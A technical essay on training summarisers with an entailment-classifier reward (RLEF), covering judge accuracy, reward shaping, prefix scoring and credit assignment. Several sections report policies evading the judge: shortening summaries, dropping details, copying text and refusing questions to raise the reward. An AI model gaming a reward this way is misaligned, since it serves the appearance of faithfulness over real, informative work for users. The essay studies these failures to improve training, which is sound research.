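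The human-feedback summaries on TL;DR were also ten words longer on average, and every extra claim is another chance to make a mistake. The human-feedback reward reflected whatever people liked in a summary, while RLEF rewarded only faithfulness, and the comparison used measures of faithfulness and no human ratings. The comparison also can't show where in a summary to give the reward, since Stiennon and colleagues likewise gave one reward for the entire summary.

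### Claiming less

The classifier does not penalise omissions, so a policy can score well by making fewer claims. The average XSum summary from RLEF<sub>L</sub> was 18% shorter than the supervised model's.

To see what was changing, Roit and colleagues took 200 validation articles and had RLEF<sub>H</sub> summarise them at intervals of 4,000 training steps. They then studied 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict had flipped from one version to the next. Most summaries flipped only once, from rejected to accepted, and usually kept the same main clause and participants. The changes were local:

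- In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, such as a time, a place or a cause.
- In 16 it had changed the claim itself.
- In 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader. Two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth".
- In 8 it had swapped one detail for another.

Some summaries changed in more than one way. In one about a boy's death at a water park, two people arrested on suspicion of manslaughter became two people arrested after the death, and the boy's age changed from three to four.

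Dropping a detail is a loss only if the article supported it. Suppose the "storm" summary of the ferry article shrank to "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings". This would be an improvement, because the policy would have removed an invented cause. But the article gives the actual cause, so replacing "storm" with "flood" would have been better. Roit and colleagues did not count how many of the dropped details had support, so the 27 cases are a mixture of repairs and losses. They also examined only the milder variant, whose summaries had shrunk by 7%.

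Roit and colleagues trained models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters with the same settings. Entailment rose at every size. The two larger models kept their summaries at roughly the original length, but the smallest began to write summaries half as long as the references. The researchers offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better at satisfying the reward and the KL penalty together, and a larger anchor model may give lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which would make the penalty more effective. Small models don't always shorten their summaries this much, though, and the one compared with CLIFF averaged 17.7 words, down from 20.5.

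A weaker KL penalty or a higher sampling temperature raised entailment and lowered ROUGE. Weakening the penalty also shortened the summaries, as the policy learned to avoid inconsistencies by mentioning fewer details. Roit and colleagues suspect that the more varied samples at higher temperatures helped the policy explore further from the references. Lower temperatures kept summaries closer to the usual length and, at any given penalty strength, led the policy to use more of the article's own words. But these summaries were entailed less often, so sharing words with the article does not guarantee faithfulness.

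A more severe case is long-form question answering. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of supported sentences, so an answer of one supported sentence earned full marks. With plain GRPO, the answers of a 9-billion-parameter model shrank from 74 words to 14 while the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and a measure of whether answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

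Penalties mostly changed how the model avoided risky claims. A KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but the model's answers became shorter and less informative, and its refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. A penalty for copying made it refuse 64.5% of questions. RLEF had a milder version of this problem, perhaps because XSum summaries are only one sentence long, so a policy can drop details but not whole sentences.

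Length alone doesn't reveal this kind of evasion. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model trained to raise its precision, the proportion of facts in its answers that are correct. Precision rose by 24.7 points and the answers became more detailed, but a judge preferred them to the original model's only 43.5% of the time because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised that rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all the gain in precision. Adding a relevance reward to an entailment reward for summaries might also help, since "There were no injuries" would score poorly on relevance.

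### Errors that the classifier accepted

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the RLEF<sub>L</sub> summaries, but human raters found only 56.6% fully supported. To explain the gap, Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries out of 100 that a majority of raters had rejected. Only five contained contradictions, and another five contained major hallucinations. In 28 the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador. He was an ambassador, but the article mentioned him without saying what he did.

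The classifier had accepted most of these 28 summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that the classifier's knowledge may have interfered. A large language model has learned many facts about public figures, and a classifier built from one may accept a familiar fact even when the document doesn't contain it.

Before the training, the classifier accepted 63.9% of the supervised model's summaries and people accepted 27.3%, so at least 37 in every 100 contained errors that the classifier missed. After the training, that minimum barely changed, at 38 in every 100 for RLEF<sub>L</sub>, but the share of summaries that the classifier rejected fell from 36.1% to 5.3%. Both minimums are rough because the human ratings cover only 100 articles.

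The simplest explanation is that training removed nearly all the errors the classifier could detect and left the others about as common as before. Encouragingly, the policy does not seem to have learned to exploit the classifier's flaws, since scores from human raters rose by 29 points, almost as much as the classifier's 31. But if the explanation is right, more training with the same classifier would have achieved little. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot correct errors that the reward does not detect.

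The milder methods did worse in this respect. RLEF<sub>H</sub> gained 19 points when the classifier judged the summaries and 12 when people did, and Filtered gained 11 and 4. Perhaps many summaries had several errors, and these methods removed the one the classifier detected but left another that people would still reject.

### How accurate are judges now?

The classifier in RLEF dates from 2022, and later tests show that a similar one does poorly on summaries from newer language models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* includes TrueTeacher, a closely related classifier that is also an 11-billion-parameter T5. On summaries from older systems, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 77.6%. Guessing would give 50%. On three sets of summaries from newer models, it scored between 53.3% and 61.6%. The lowest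 score was on FaithBench, a deliberately difficult set whose articles were selected partly using TrueTeacher. Newer models make subtler errors, so a classifier that could correct a summariser in 2023 may do little to improve a current one.

General-purpose language models make better judges. In the same comparison, GPT-4o averaged 77.4% across the four sets with its best prompt. By October 2026, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had reported 82.7% for OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data. The paper also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts, much like RLEF's classifier. The best of these, from Perplexity, matched gpt-6-sol's score.

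Models with equal scores can make opposite errors, however. Gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the texts with unsupported content but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. The Perplexity model missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Used as rewards, they would probably train different summarisers. Gpt-6-sol would often penalise faithful summaries, which could push a policy towards cautious wording or copying. The Perplexity model would leave nearly a third of the unfaithful texts unpenalised, as RLEF's classifier did with small additions.

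Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. At the prices Liu and colleagues recorded, judging the summaries from an RLEF run, about 640,000 of them, would cost about $2,600 with gpt-6-sol and $22 with the Perplexity model, if the texts were of similar length. Overconfident judges are more of a problem, because RLEF's logarithmic reward magnifies the effect of confident false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that the decision models were overconfident and the GPT-6 models more so.

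#### True details that the document lacks

Large language models from 2024 still had the weakness behind the "Irish Ambassador". In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four of these models to list every unsupported claim in a set of summaries. The best F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 0.67. For all four models, the most common type of missed error was a correct fact that the source did not contain.

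They then tested whether the models' background knowledge explained the misses. Annotators replaced the true additions that the models had missed with similar false ones, such as the wrong British city for a protest. The source supported neither version, so a judge that relied only on the source should have treated them alike. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false versions, so it had evidently been checking the summaries partly against its background knowledge.

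Results on FaithBench suggest the same. Its annotators used the label "benign" for details that are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a judge that is given human annotations of other summaries of the same article. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%, excluding the benign cases. When the judge could choose between "consistent", "benign" and "unwanted", it labelled 51 of the 84 benign summaries "consistent" and only 10 "benign". Leniency alone doesn't explain this, because the judge could have labelled harmless additions "benign".

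Judges of question answering behave similarly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges on reference answers that conflicted with their beliefs. The judges tended to follow their beliefs over the reference, and their accuracy recovered almost completely when the two agreed.

The newest judges may have improved on this. Gpt-6-sol's miss rate on RAGTruth is 5.9%, so it probably has no large blind spot on that dataset. But a judge that flags more than a quarter of sound texts will catch some errors by chance, and Liu and colleagues did not report true additions separately.

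Papers disagree about whether such additions matter. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) objects to checking summaries only against their source, because this treats helpful context and fabrication as the same fault. It argues that human writers more often add context on purpose, while language models more often make things up. *TRUE* accepts only what the source supports, partly because this makes the task better defined.

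The strict view has a practical advantage when used as a reward. If the classifier accepts familiar facts that are missing from the source, the policy learns that it can add them. That is harmless when the facts are correct, but news is often about things that have changed, and the classifier's information may be out of date. For example, it may accept a summary that names last year's ambassador.

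#### Faults in the human labels

Some apparent errors by judges are errors in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human labels on two sets of news summaries. The models' verdicts matched the labels 86% to 89% of the time. That is a modest result on one of the sets, where approving every summary would have scored 81.6%. But when both models contradicted the label, two human reviewers found the models right in 71% of cases on one set and 87% on the other. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

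Annotators also seem to overlook isolated errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence on four benchmarks. A summary with one unsupported sentence is unfaithful, so the human label should follow the worst sentence. On two benchmarks, the label followed the average across sentences more closely for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. On one benchmark, all five models flagged the same sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of these sentences and found 22 unfaithful.

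A strict judge can therefore lose marks for correct verdicts. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that about 16% of the examples they drew from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of models. RLEF's raters had less scope for such mistakes because they read single sentences and had instructions to reject any deviation. If they overlooked some errors, the true share of faithful summaries was lower than 56.6%, and the classifier was even more lenient than it appears.

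### The judge or the terminal reward?

The small additions survived training mainly because the classifier failed to detect them. If it labels a summary containing "Irish Ambassador" as entailed, the summary gets a high reward whether the reward is given at the EOS token or at the word "Ambassador". A better classifier could fix this without changing where the reward is given.

The shortening is harder to attribute. Some of it should occur wherever the reward falls, because the ideal policy favours safe summaries over informative ones that the classifier scores poorly. But rewarding only the last token could add to it. If the policy samples many summaries of many articles and each gets a single score, those with fewer details will tend to score better. That pattern is easy to learn because it holds for almost every article, whereas "flood" being right and "storm" being wrong holds for only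 one. A reward on the word "storm" might teach the policy to replace it, while a reward for the whole summary teaches it to leave out the cause.

RLEF's results fit either explanation. Roit and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the temperature and the model size, but every run gave the entailment reward at the end. They note that a question-based judge could assign the reward to the offending tokens, though more slowly, and that scoring smaller blocks of text could help with long summaries. They tried neither, and their summaries were mostly single sentences. The collapse of the smallest model doesn't show which explanation is right either. The larger models kept their length with the same judge and the same terminal reward, so neither is enough to cause a collapse by itself.

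The experiments on long answers come closer to a test. Pham and colleagues began with a reward that scored each sentence separately, but plain GRPO averaged the scores and applied the average to the whole answer. One of their baselines instead credited each sentence with its own score. Models trained this way still drifted into copying or into shorter or emptier answers in nearly every combination of model and dataset. Pham and colleagues avoided all three problems only when they also withheld credit from sentences that were copied or said nothing beyond the question. The models then wrote a median of 46% more supported sentences of their own than before training.

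So on that task, finer-grained rewards alone did not stop the policy from evading the judge; what was rewarded also had to change. The same may hold for summaries, but a single-sentence summary leaves less room for evasion, and its errors often come down to one word. For a summary of that length, a sentence-level reward would be no finer-grained than RLEF's.

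## Why does every token but the last receive zero?

Roit and colleagues give the entailment reward only at the EOS token because their classifier is designed for complete, grammatical summaries, and an unfinished summary is incomplete and often ungrammatical. This is a fair reason to distrust the classifier's scores for single words, but it doesn't apply to the sentences of a longer summary, each of which is complete. Even for single words, bad scores would do less harm than one might expect, because they can be used as rewards in a way that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

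### What entailment classifiers learn from

Here is one labelled pair from each of three large datasets used to train entailment classifiers:

| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | "A soccer game with multiple males playing." | "Some men are playing a sport." | entailment |
| MultiNLI | "I am a lacto-vegetarian." | "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." | neutral |
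| ANLI | A 90-word item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name | "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." | entailment |

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* introduced SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Workers read the caption of a photo they could not see, then wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI, whose 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, for which writers received a passage and a target label and tried to write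 a hypothesis that a current model would get wrong.

According to *TRUE*, RLEF's classifier trained on ANLI for 25,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about five passes through the 162,865 training pairs.

The hypotheses in these datasets are short and nearly always finished. In SNLI they average 8.3 tokens. A parser recognised 89% of SNLI's hypotheses and 98% of MultiNLI's as sentences. SNLI also allowed bare noun phrases, such as "a man on a bench", but these are complete as captions. A classifier trained on such examples doesn't learn how to handle unfinished text like "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday".

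The document also differs from the classifier's training data. Premises average 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MultiNLI, and the passages in ANLI's first round run from 250 to 600 characters, or roughly 40 to 100 words. XSum articles are several times longer. Roit and colleagues used the classifier on them anyway, and it worked well enough to double the share of faithful summaries. So a mismatch with the training data doesn't by itself rule out an input. That depends on how badly the classifier does on it, which only a test can show.

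### Verdicts in mid-sentence

Errors often appear late in a sentence. Suppose an article reports two arrests after a boy's death and gives no grounds for them. It supports the words "Two people have been arrested", but not the continuation "on suspicion of manslaughter". A verdict on each prefix (the part of the summary written so far) would show where the error was, because it would be favourable up to "arrested" and unfavourable once "manslaughter" appeared.

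In other sentences, later words reverse the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose the article reports that a rumour about the mayor resigning was untrue, and the summary is "Claims that the mayor resigned were false". A classifier might read the first five words as a report of a resignation and reject them, then accept the whole sentence. Many prefixes, such as "The Skelby", contain no claim.

Judging a prefix therefore requires a different definition of entailment. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) counts a prefix as entailed if some sensible completion would turn it into a text that the document entails. "The Skelby" and "Claims that the mayor resigned" both meet this definition.

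Under this definition, the correct verdict can change at most once as the prefix grows, from pass to fail. If the document entails some completion of a long prefix, that text also completes every shorter prefix, so the shorter ones pass too. For the "storm" summary of the ferry article, an ideal prefix judge would accept every prefix up to the ninth word and reject every prefix that includes "storm". These verdicts would locate the error, which RLEF's single verdict can't do.

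The definition needs the word "sensible" because a determined writer could make almost any prefix count as entailed by choosing the right continuation. For example, "The mayor resigned" could be followed by "according to a rumour that turned out to be false." Harary and colleagues avoid this problem by working backwards from finished summaries. They locate the first unsupported span in each one. Prefixes that stop before the span count as entailed, and prefixes that contain all of it count as not entailed.

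### Paying each token for the change it causes

With a score for every prefix, a developer could pay each token for the change in score that it causes. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, did this for machine translation. Their score was based on BLEU, which measures how many words and word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. If R is the score of a text, the reward for the n-th token is

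$$r(y_n) = R(y_1, \dots, y_n) - R(y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. For a text of N tokens,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(y_n) = R(y_1, \dots, y_N) - R(\text{empty text})$$

In translation, the empty text scores zero, so the rewards add up to the final score. With an entailment reward, R would be the logarithm of the classifier's probability, and an empty summary would score whatever the classifier returned for it. That score depends only on the document, so it can't favour one summary of the document over another.

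The table applies the scheme to the "storm" summary, with invented probabilities from an ideal prefix judge and an erratic one. Each row gives the total reward for the words added since the row above, and the last row of words includes the EOS token.

| Words added | Ideal judge: probability | Payment | Erratic judge: probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | – |
| The Skelby ferry missed | 0.95 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.15 |
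| its Monday crossings | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| after a | 0.95 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.81 |
| storm | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.35 | −0.13 |
| flooded its engine room. | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | −1.95 |
| **Total** | | −2.94 | | −2.94 |

The ideal judge assigns the whole loss to "storm". The erratic judge penalises an opening that contains no error, rewards "its Monday crossings" for completing a clause, and barely changes its score at the error. But both judges' rewards add up to the same total, which differs from RLEF's terminal reward of −3.00 only by the constant for the empty summary.

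### Bad prefix scores don't change the goal

One might expect the erratic judge to teach the policy the wrong thing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that rewards of this form cannot change which policy is best. Their theorem concerns a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. Here, a state is the document together with the unfinished summary. The developer adds a shaping reward to the original reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

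$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The factor γ discounts later rewards and is 1 in RLEF. Adding F to the original reward does not change which policies are optimal.

Klassen (2016) sets out the proof in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s. Adding F changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. The identity holds for any policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

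Without discounting, the potential has to be zero at the end of the sequence. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore used the prefix score as the potential for unfinished translations and zero for finished ones. Applying this to RLEF gives each token before EOS the change in Φ, and gives EOS R(y) minus the potential of the last unfinished prefix. These rewards add up to R(y) minus the potential of the empty summary, whatever scores the classifier gives the prefixes in between, so RLEF's ideal policy, π*, doesn't change.

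This protection depends on penalising falls as well as rewarding rises. Klassen recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A summariser with the same kind of reward would have an incentive to write sentences that look false and then recover, like the one about the mayor. Rewarding each token with the prefix's log-probability, instead of the change in it, would also be a mistake. Every token whose prefix had a probability below one would then receive a negative reward, and the policy could do better by stopping early. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), any shaping reward that doesn't come from a potential changes the best policy in at least one decision problem.

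So the classifier's training on complete sentences suggests that prefix rewards could make the right policy slower to learn, not that they would lead to the wrong one. A bad potential can slow convergence and waste exploration. Wiewiora (2011) shows that, for several algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as starting with different initial values. Erratic prefix scores would then be like bad initial values that training has to correct. RLEF learns a policy and a critic instead of action values, so the comparison is loose.

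Klassen points out that the best potential is the expected reward of an optimal policy from the current state. Each token would then receive a reward equal to how much it raised or lowered the summary's expected reward, and the learner would not need to estimate later rewards.

### What shaping did for translation

Shaped rewards helped translation a little in one set of experiments and made almost no difference in another. Bahdanau and colleagues trained on about 153,000 German-to-English pairs, and their best validation BLEU was 23.16 with shaping and 22.61 without it.

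Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, made the comparison with stronger models and three translation tasks, averaging at least five runs of each setting:

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Terminal reward | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Shaped reward | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |

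Shaping added 0.02 points at most. The method of generating translations during training mattered more. With the terminal reward, replacing random sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most probable candidates, lowered scores by 0.16 to 0.28 points.

The way the rewards enter the update probably explains much of this. Wu and colleagues updated each token according to the sum of all the rewards from that token onwards. Because of the cancellation, that sum is the final score minus the score of the prefix before the token:

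$$\sum_{k=n}^{N} r(y_k) = R(y_1, \dots, y_N) - R(y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

With the ideal judge, this comes to −2.94 for "storm". It also comes to −2.94 for each of the nine words before it, because the penalty for "storm" comes after them. Only the six tokens after "storm" are not penalised for it. Even perfect prefix scores, used this way, don't separate "Skelby" from "storm".

Wu and colleagues also subtracted a learned estimate of the expected reward from each token's sum. Such an estimate can capture some of the information a prefix score would provide, which leaves less for shaping to add. Reinforcement learning gained only 0.2 to 0.4 points over imitation in total, so there wasn't much room for shaping to make a difference.

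Bahdanau and colleagues used shaping for a different reason. Their critic learned by comparing its predictions from one token to the next, and they thought a single reward at the end gave it too sparse a signal. Their work is the closer precedent for RLEF, which also has a critic, but a gain of half a BLEU point on one small dataset is weak evidence that RLEF would benefit from shaping.

Partial outputs were also easier to score in translation. BLEU counts matches with a reference, which takes almost no computation and works as easily on half a sentence as on a whole one. An entailment classifier may be wrong about half a sentence, and it must process the article to produce any score.

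### How bad are the prefix scores?

Harary and colleagues measured how well entailment classifiers handle unfinished text. They trained MiniTrue, a classifier with a billion parameters, on ordinary entailment examples and labelled summaries. On complete summaries, it ranked a faithful summary above an unfaithful one 85.3% of the time on average, close to the 87.8% achieved by an 11-billion-parameter classifier related to RLEF's. They then trained MiniTrue further on prefixes to produce MiniTruePrefixes.

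One test set came from SummEdits, in which language models had made small changes to faithful news summaries. The other came from RAGTruth. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unfaithful prefixes:

| Classifier | SummEdits | RAGTruth | First third of a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 | 4.9 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 | 27.0 |

Roit and colleagues were right to be wary, because a classifier without training on prefixes detected almost nothing in the first third of a sentence. The low scores on RAGTruth are partly due to the fact that only about 8% of its prefixes are unfaithful, so even a modest rate of false alarms lowers F1. But MiniTruePrefixes did much better on the same prefixes, so the lack of suitable training clearly matters. The tests include neither RLEF's own classifier nor a large general-purpose language model, which might need less training because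 a prompt can explain that the text is unfinished.

Incompleteness itself seems to be a smaller problem. Harary and colleagues examined 60 mistakes that MiniTruePrefixes made on RAGTruth and attributed only five to prefixes that were too short or ambiguous to judge. Most of the others were errors that also occur with complete sentences, such as missed inferences and overreliance on shared wording.

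However, Harary and colleagues left the hardest prefixes out of the test sets. These prefixes stop partway through an unsupported span, so they have no clear label. Unsupported spans average about 12 tokens in RAGTruth and 4 in SummEdits. A token-level reward would depend on these prefixes. In the arrest example, it matters whether the score falls at "suspicion", at "manslaughter" or several words later, and the F1 scores don't measure this.

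#### Using the scores while writing

Further evidence comes from decoding methods, which use a classifier to steer word choice without training the summariser. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports mixed results from scoring partial summaries directly, and concludes that faithfulness measures need a full summary to work well. In its main method, the summariser therefore quickly writes the rest of the summary for each candidate word, and the faithfulness measure scores the completed text.

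Looking ahead gives the classifier the kind of input it was trained on, but it can lower a candidate's score because of an error that comes later. If the summariser would complete "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings after a" with "storm flooded its engine room", those nine faithful words get a low score even though "flood" could still come next.

Harary and colleagues scored the prefixes themselves and penalised any candidate word that the classifier thought more likely unfaithful than faithful. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the resulting XSum summaries that a separate classifier found supported:

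| Size of summariser | No steering | Steered by MiniTrue | Steered by MiniTruePrefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 | 79.7 | 87.0 |

MiniTrue's prefix scores were poor, but they still helped the two smaller summarisers. For the smallest, they worked better than looking ahead with the same classifier, which reached 70.9. They made the largest summariser worse, presumably because its own choices were already better than those the scores favoured. After the classifier was trained on prefixes, it helped all three.

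Decoding tests prefix scores more harshly than training would. During decoding, a bad prefix score directly changes which word is chosen, and nothing later corrects it. In training with potential-based rewards, the reward for the finished summary would still determine which policy is best. Harary and colleagues propose token-level rewards as future work but didn't train a summariser with them.

### The cost of a verdict at every token

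Running RLEF's classifier on prefixes would also take a lot of compute. T5 processes the document and the summary together, and its representation of each part depends on every other part. Adding a word to the summary therefore changes the representation of the whole document, so the classifier must reprocess both texts for each prefix. At 25 tokens per summary, the roughly 640,000 summaries in a training run would need about 16 million passes through an 11-billion-parameter model instead of 640,000.

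MiniTruePrefixes avoids most of this work because it reads from left to right. Its computations for the article and earlier words remain valid when a new word is added, so it can reuse them. Steering made the smallest summariser up to 2.9 times slower and the 8-billion-parameter one 1.4 times slower, even though the classifier typically scored several candidates for each word. Looking ahead took about 26 times as long as scoring prefixes.

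Training should take even less compute, because the policy has already generated the summary and there are no alternative candidates to score. A left-to-right classifier could in principle classify every prefix in a single pass over the finished summary. The high compute requirement comes from the design of RLEF's classifier, and a developer who wanted prefix rewards could choose a different design.

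### Whole sentences are a different case

The need for complete, grammatical input explains why the reward waits for the end of a sentence, but not why it should wait for the end of a summary with several sentences. A single sentence is closer to the classifier's training examples than a whole paragraph is. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) scores each sentence of a summary separately and then averages the scores, as some entailment rewards before RLEF did.

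Suppose a summary of the ferry article reads: "A storm stopped the Skelby ferry on Monday. It should return on Thursday." The classifier could score the first sentence when the policy finishes it, and then both sentences together. Both inputs are complete texts. Rewarding the change in score would assign the loss in score to the first sentence and give the second a reward near zero, and the shaping theorem would still apply. Scoring the two sentences together also gives the classifier the context to resolve "It", which the second sentence alone lacks.

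Harary and colleagues say in one place that RLEF gives its reward at the end of complete sentences, and in another that it gives it at the EOS token. Both descriptions are accurate on XSum, where each summary is one sentence, but they would be different training methods on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries are longer.

There may also be usable stopping points within a sentence. Harary and colleagues suggest looking for boundaries between units of meaning, where verdicts on prefixes might be more reliable. For example, "The operator cancelled all six crossings" is a complete claim even without the rest of the sentence, "and took passengers round the bay by bus". Another option is to divide the verdict on the finished summary among its tokens, which avoids running the classifier on prefixes.

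Reward models trained on human preferences usually give their reward at the end too, for a related reason. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose between finished summaries, so their reward model had no examples of how people would rate unfinished ones. The case for waiting is stronger here than it is for faithfulness. Whether a summary covers the main points depends on all its sentences, and a weak opening may turn out well once the rest is in place, but later sentences can't normally make up for an unsupported one.

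## How does a reward at the end reach the earlier words?

RLEF gives every token before EOS an entailment reward of zero, but training still changes the probabilities of these tokens. The update for a token depends on its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the summary. Every token's return includes the same final reward, which makes credit assignment hard.

### One reward, sixteen returns

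In its plainest form, policy-gradient training moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n\, \nabla \log \pi(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)\right], \qquad G_n = \sum_{k=n}^{N} r(y_k)$$

The gradient of the n-th token's log-probability is the direction that makes that token more probable, and the return G<sub>n</sub> sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Suppose the classifier's log-probability for the "storm" summary of the ferry article is −3.00. If we ignore the KL penalty and the weight α, all sixteen tokens have a return of −3.00, so the update makes all of them less probable.

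This depends on not discounting the reward, a choice made by nearly everyone who trains language models on feedback. Lambert explains that the reward describes the whole text, so there is no principled reason to count it less for the early tokens.

Because the entailment reward is never positive, the plain update makes even the tokens of a good summary less probable, though only slightly. It still works on average because the probabilities at each step must sum to one, so a large cut to "storm" raises "flood" by more than a small cut to "flood" lowers it. But the updates are very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. The baseline is an estimate of the reward the policy can expect.

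Suppose the policy always begins "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings after a" and then picks "flood" with probability 0.6 or "storm" with probability 0.4. The rewards are −0.05 for "flood" and −3.00 for "storm", so the average is 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × (−3.00) = −1.23. With that average as the baseline, the tokens of the "flood" summary get +1.18 and the tokens of the "storm" summary get −1.77.

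Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update. For any prefix, the probabilities π(a) of the possible next tokens sum to one, so

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A number that doesn't depend on the chosen token therefore adds nothing on average, but it can remove much of the noise.

With the same numbers, the policy can learn to treat "storm" and "Skelby" differently. In ten summaries, "Skelby" gets +1.18 about six times and −1.77 about four times, which adds up to zero, while "storm" gets −1.77 every time it appears. So the terminal reward does push the right word down, but only after the pushes on the harmless words have cancelled out over many summaries.

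RLEF could do little of this cancelling within one article. After the critic's warm-up, it updated the policy on about 480,000 summaries, and XSum has roughly 200,000 articles, so there were only two or three summaries of each. Most of the cancelling had to happen across articles, which works better for general habits, such as adding a cause that the article doesn't give, than for facts about one ferry.

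### The critic and lambda

RLEF's baseline comes from its critic, which predicts the return separately for each prefix. Let V<sub>n</sub> be its prediction just before the n-th token, and let the prediction after EOS be zero. The surprise at each token is the reward it receives plus the change in prediction:

$$\delta_n = r(y_n) + V_{n+1} - V_n$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines these surprises into an advantage for each token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used it to teach simulated robots to walk. Without discounting, the formula is

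$$A_n = \sum_{k=n}^{N} \lambda^{k-n}\, \delta_k$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls the weight of later surprises in a token's advantage. At λ = 0, the advantage is only the token's own surprise. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V<sub>n</sub>. RLEF used λ = 0.95.

The table gives the advantages for the "storm" summary with two critics. The good critic predicts −1.23 until the tenth word and −3.00 once "storm" appears. The uninformative critic predicts −1.23 for every prefix.

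| Token | Good critic, λ = 1 | Good critic, λ = 0.95 | Good critic, λ = 0 | Uninformative critic, λ = 1 | Uninformative critic, λ = 0.95 | Uninformative critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" (1st) | −1.77 | −1.12 | 0 | −1.77 | −0.82 | 0 |
| "a" (9th) | −1.77 | −1.68 | 0 | −1.77 | −1.24 | 0 |
| "storm" (10th) | −1.77 | −1.77 | −1.77 | −1.77 | −1.30 | 0 |
| "flooded" (11th) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.77 | −1.37 | 0 |
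| EOS (16th) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.77 | −1.77 | −1.77 |

When λ = 0, a good critic puts the whole penalty on "storm", while an uninformative critic puts it all on EOS. In that one case, only the last token gets a training signal. At RLEF's setting, the uninformative critic spreads the penalty over every token but gives more of it to later ones, so EOS gets a larger penalty than "storm" only because it comes later.

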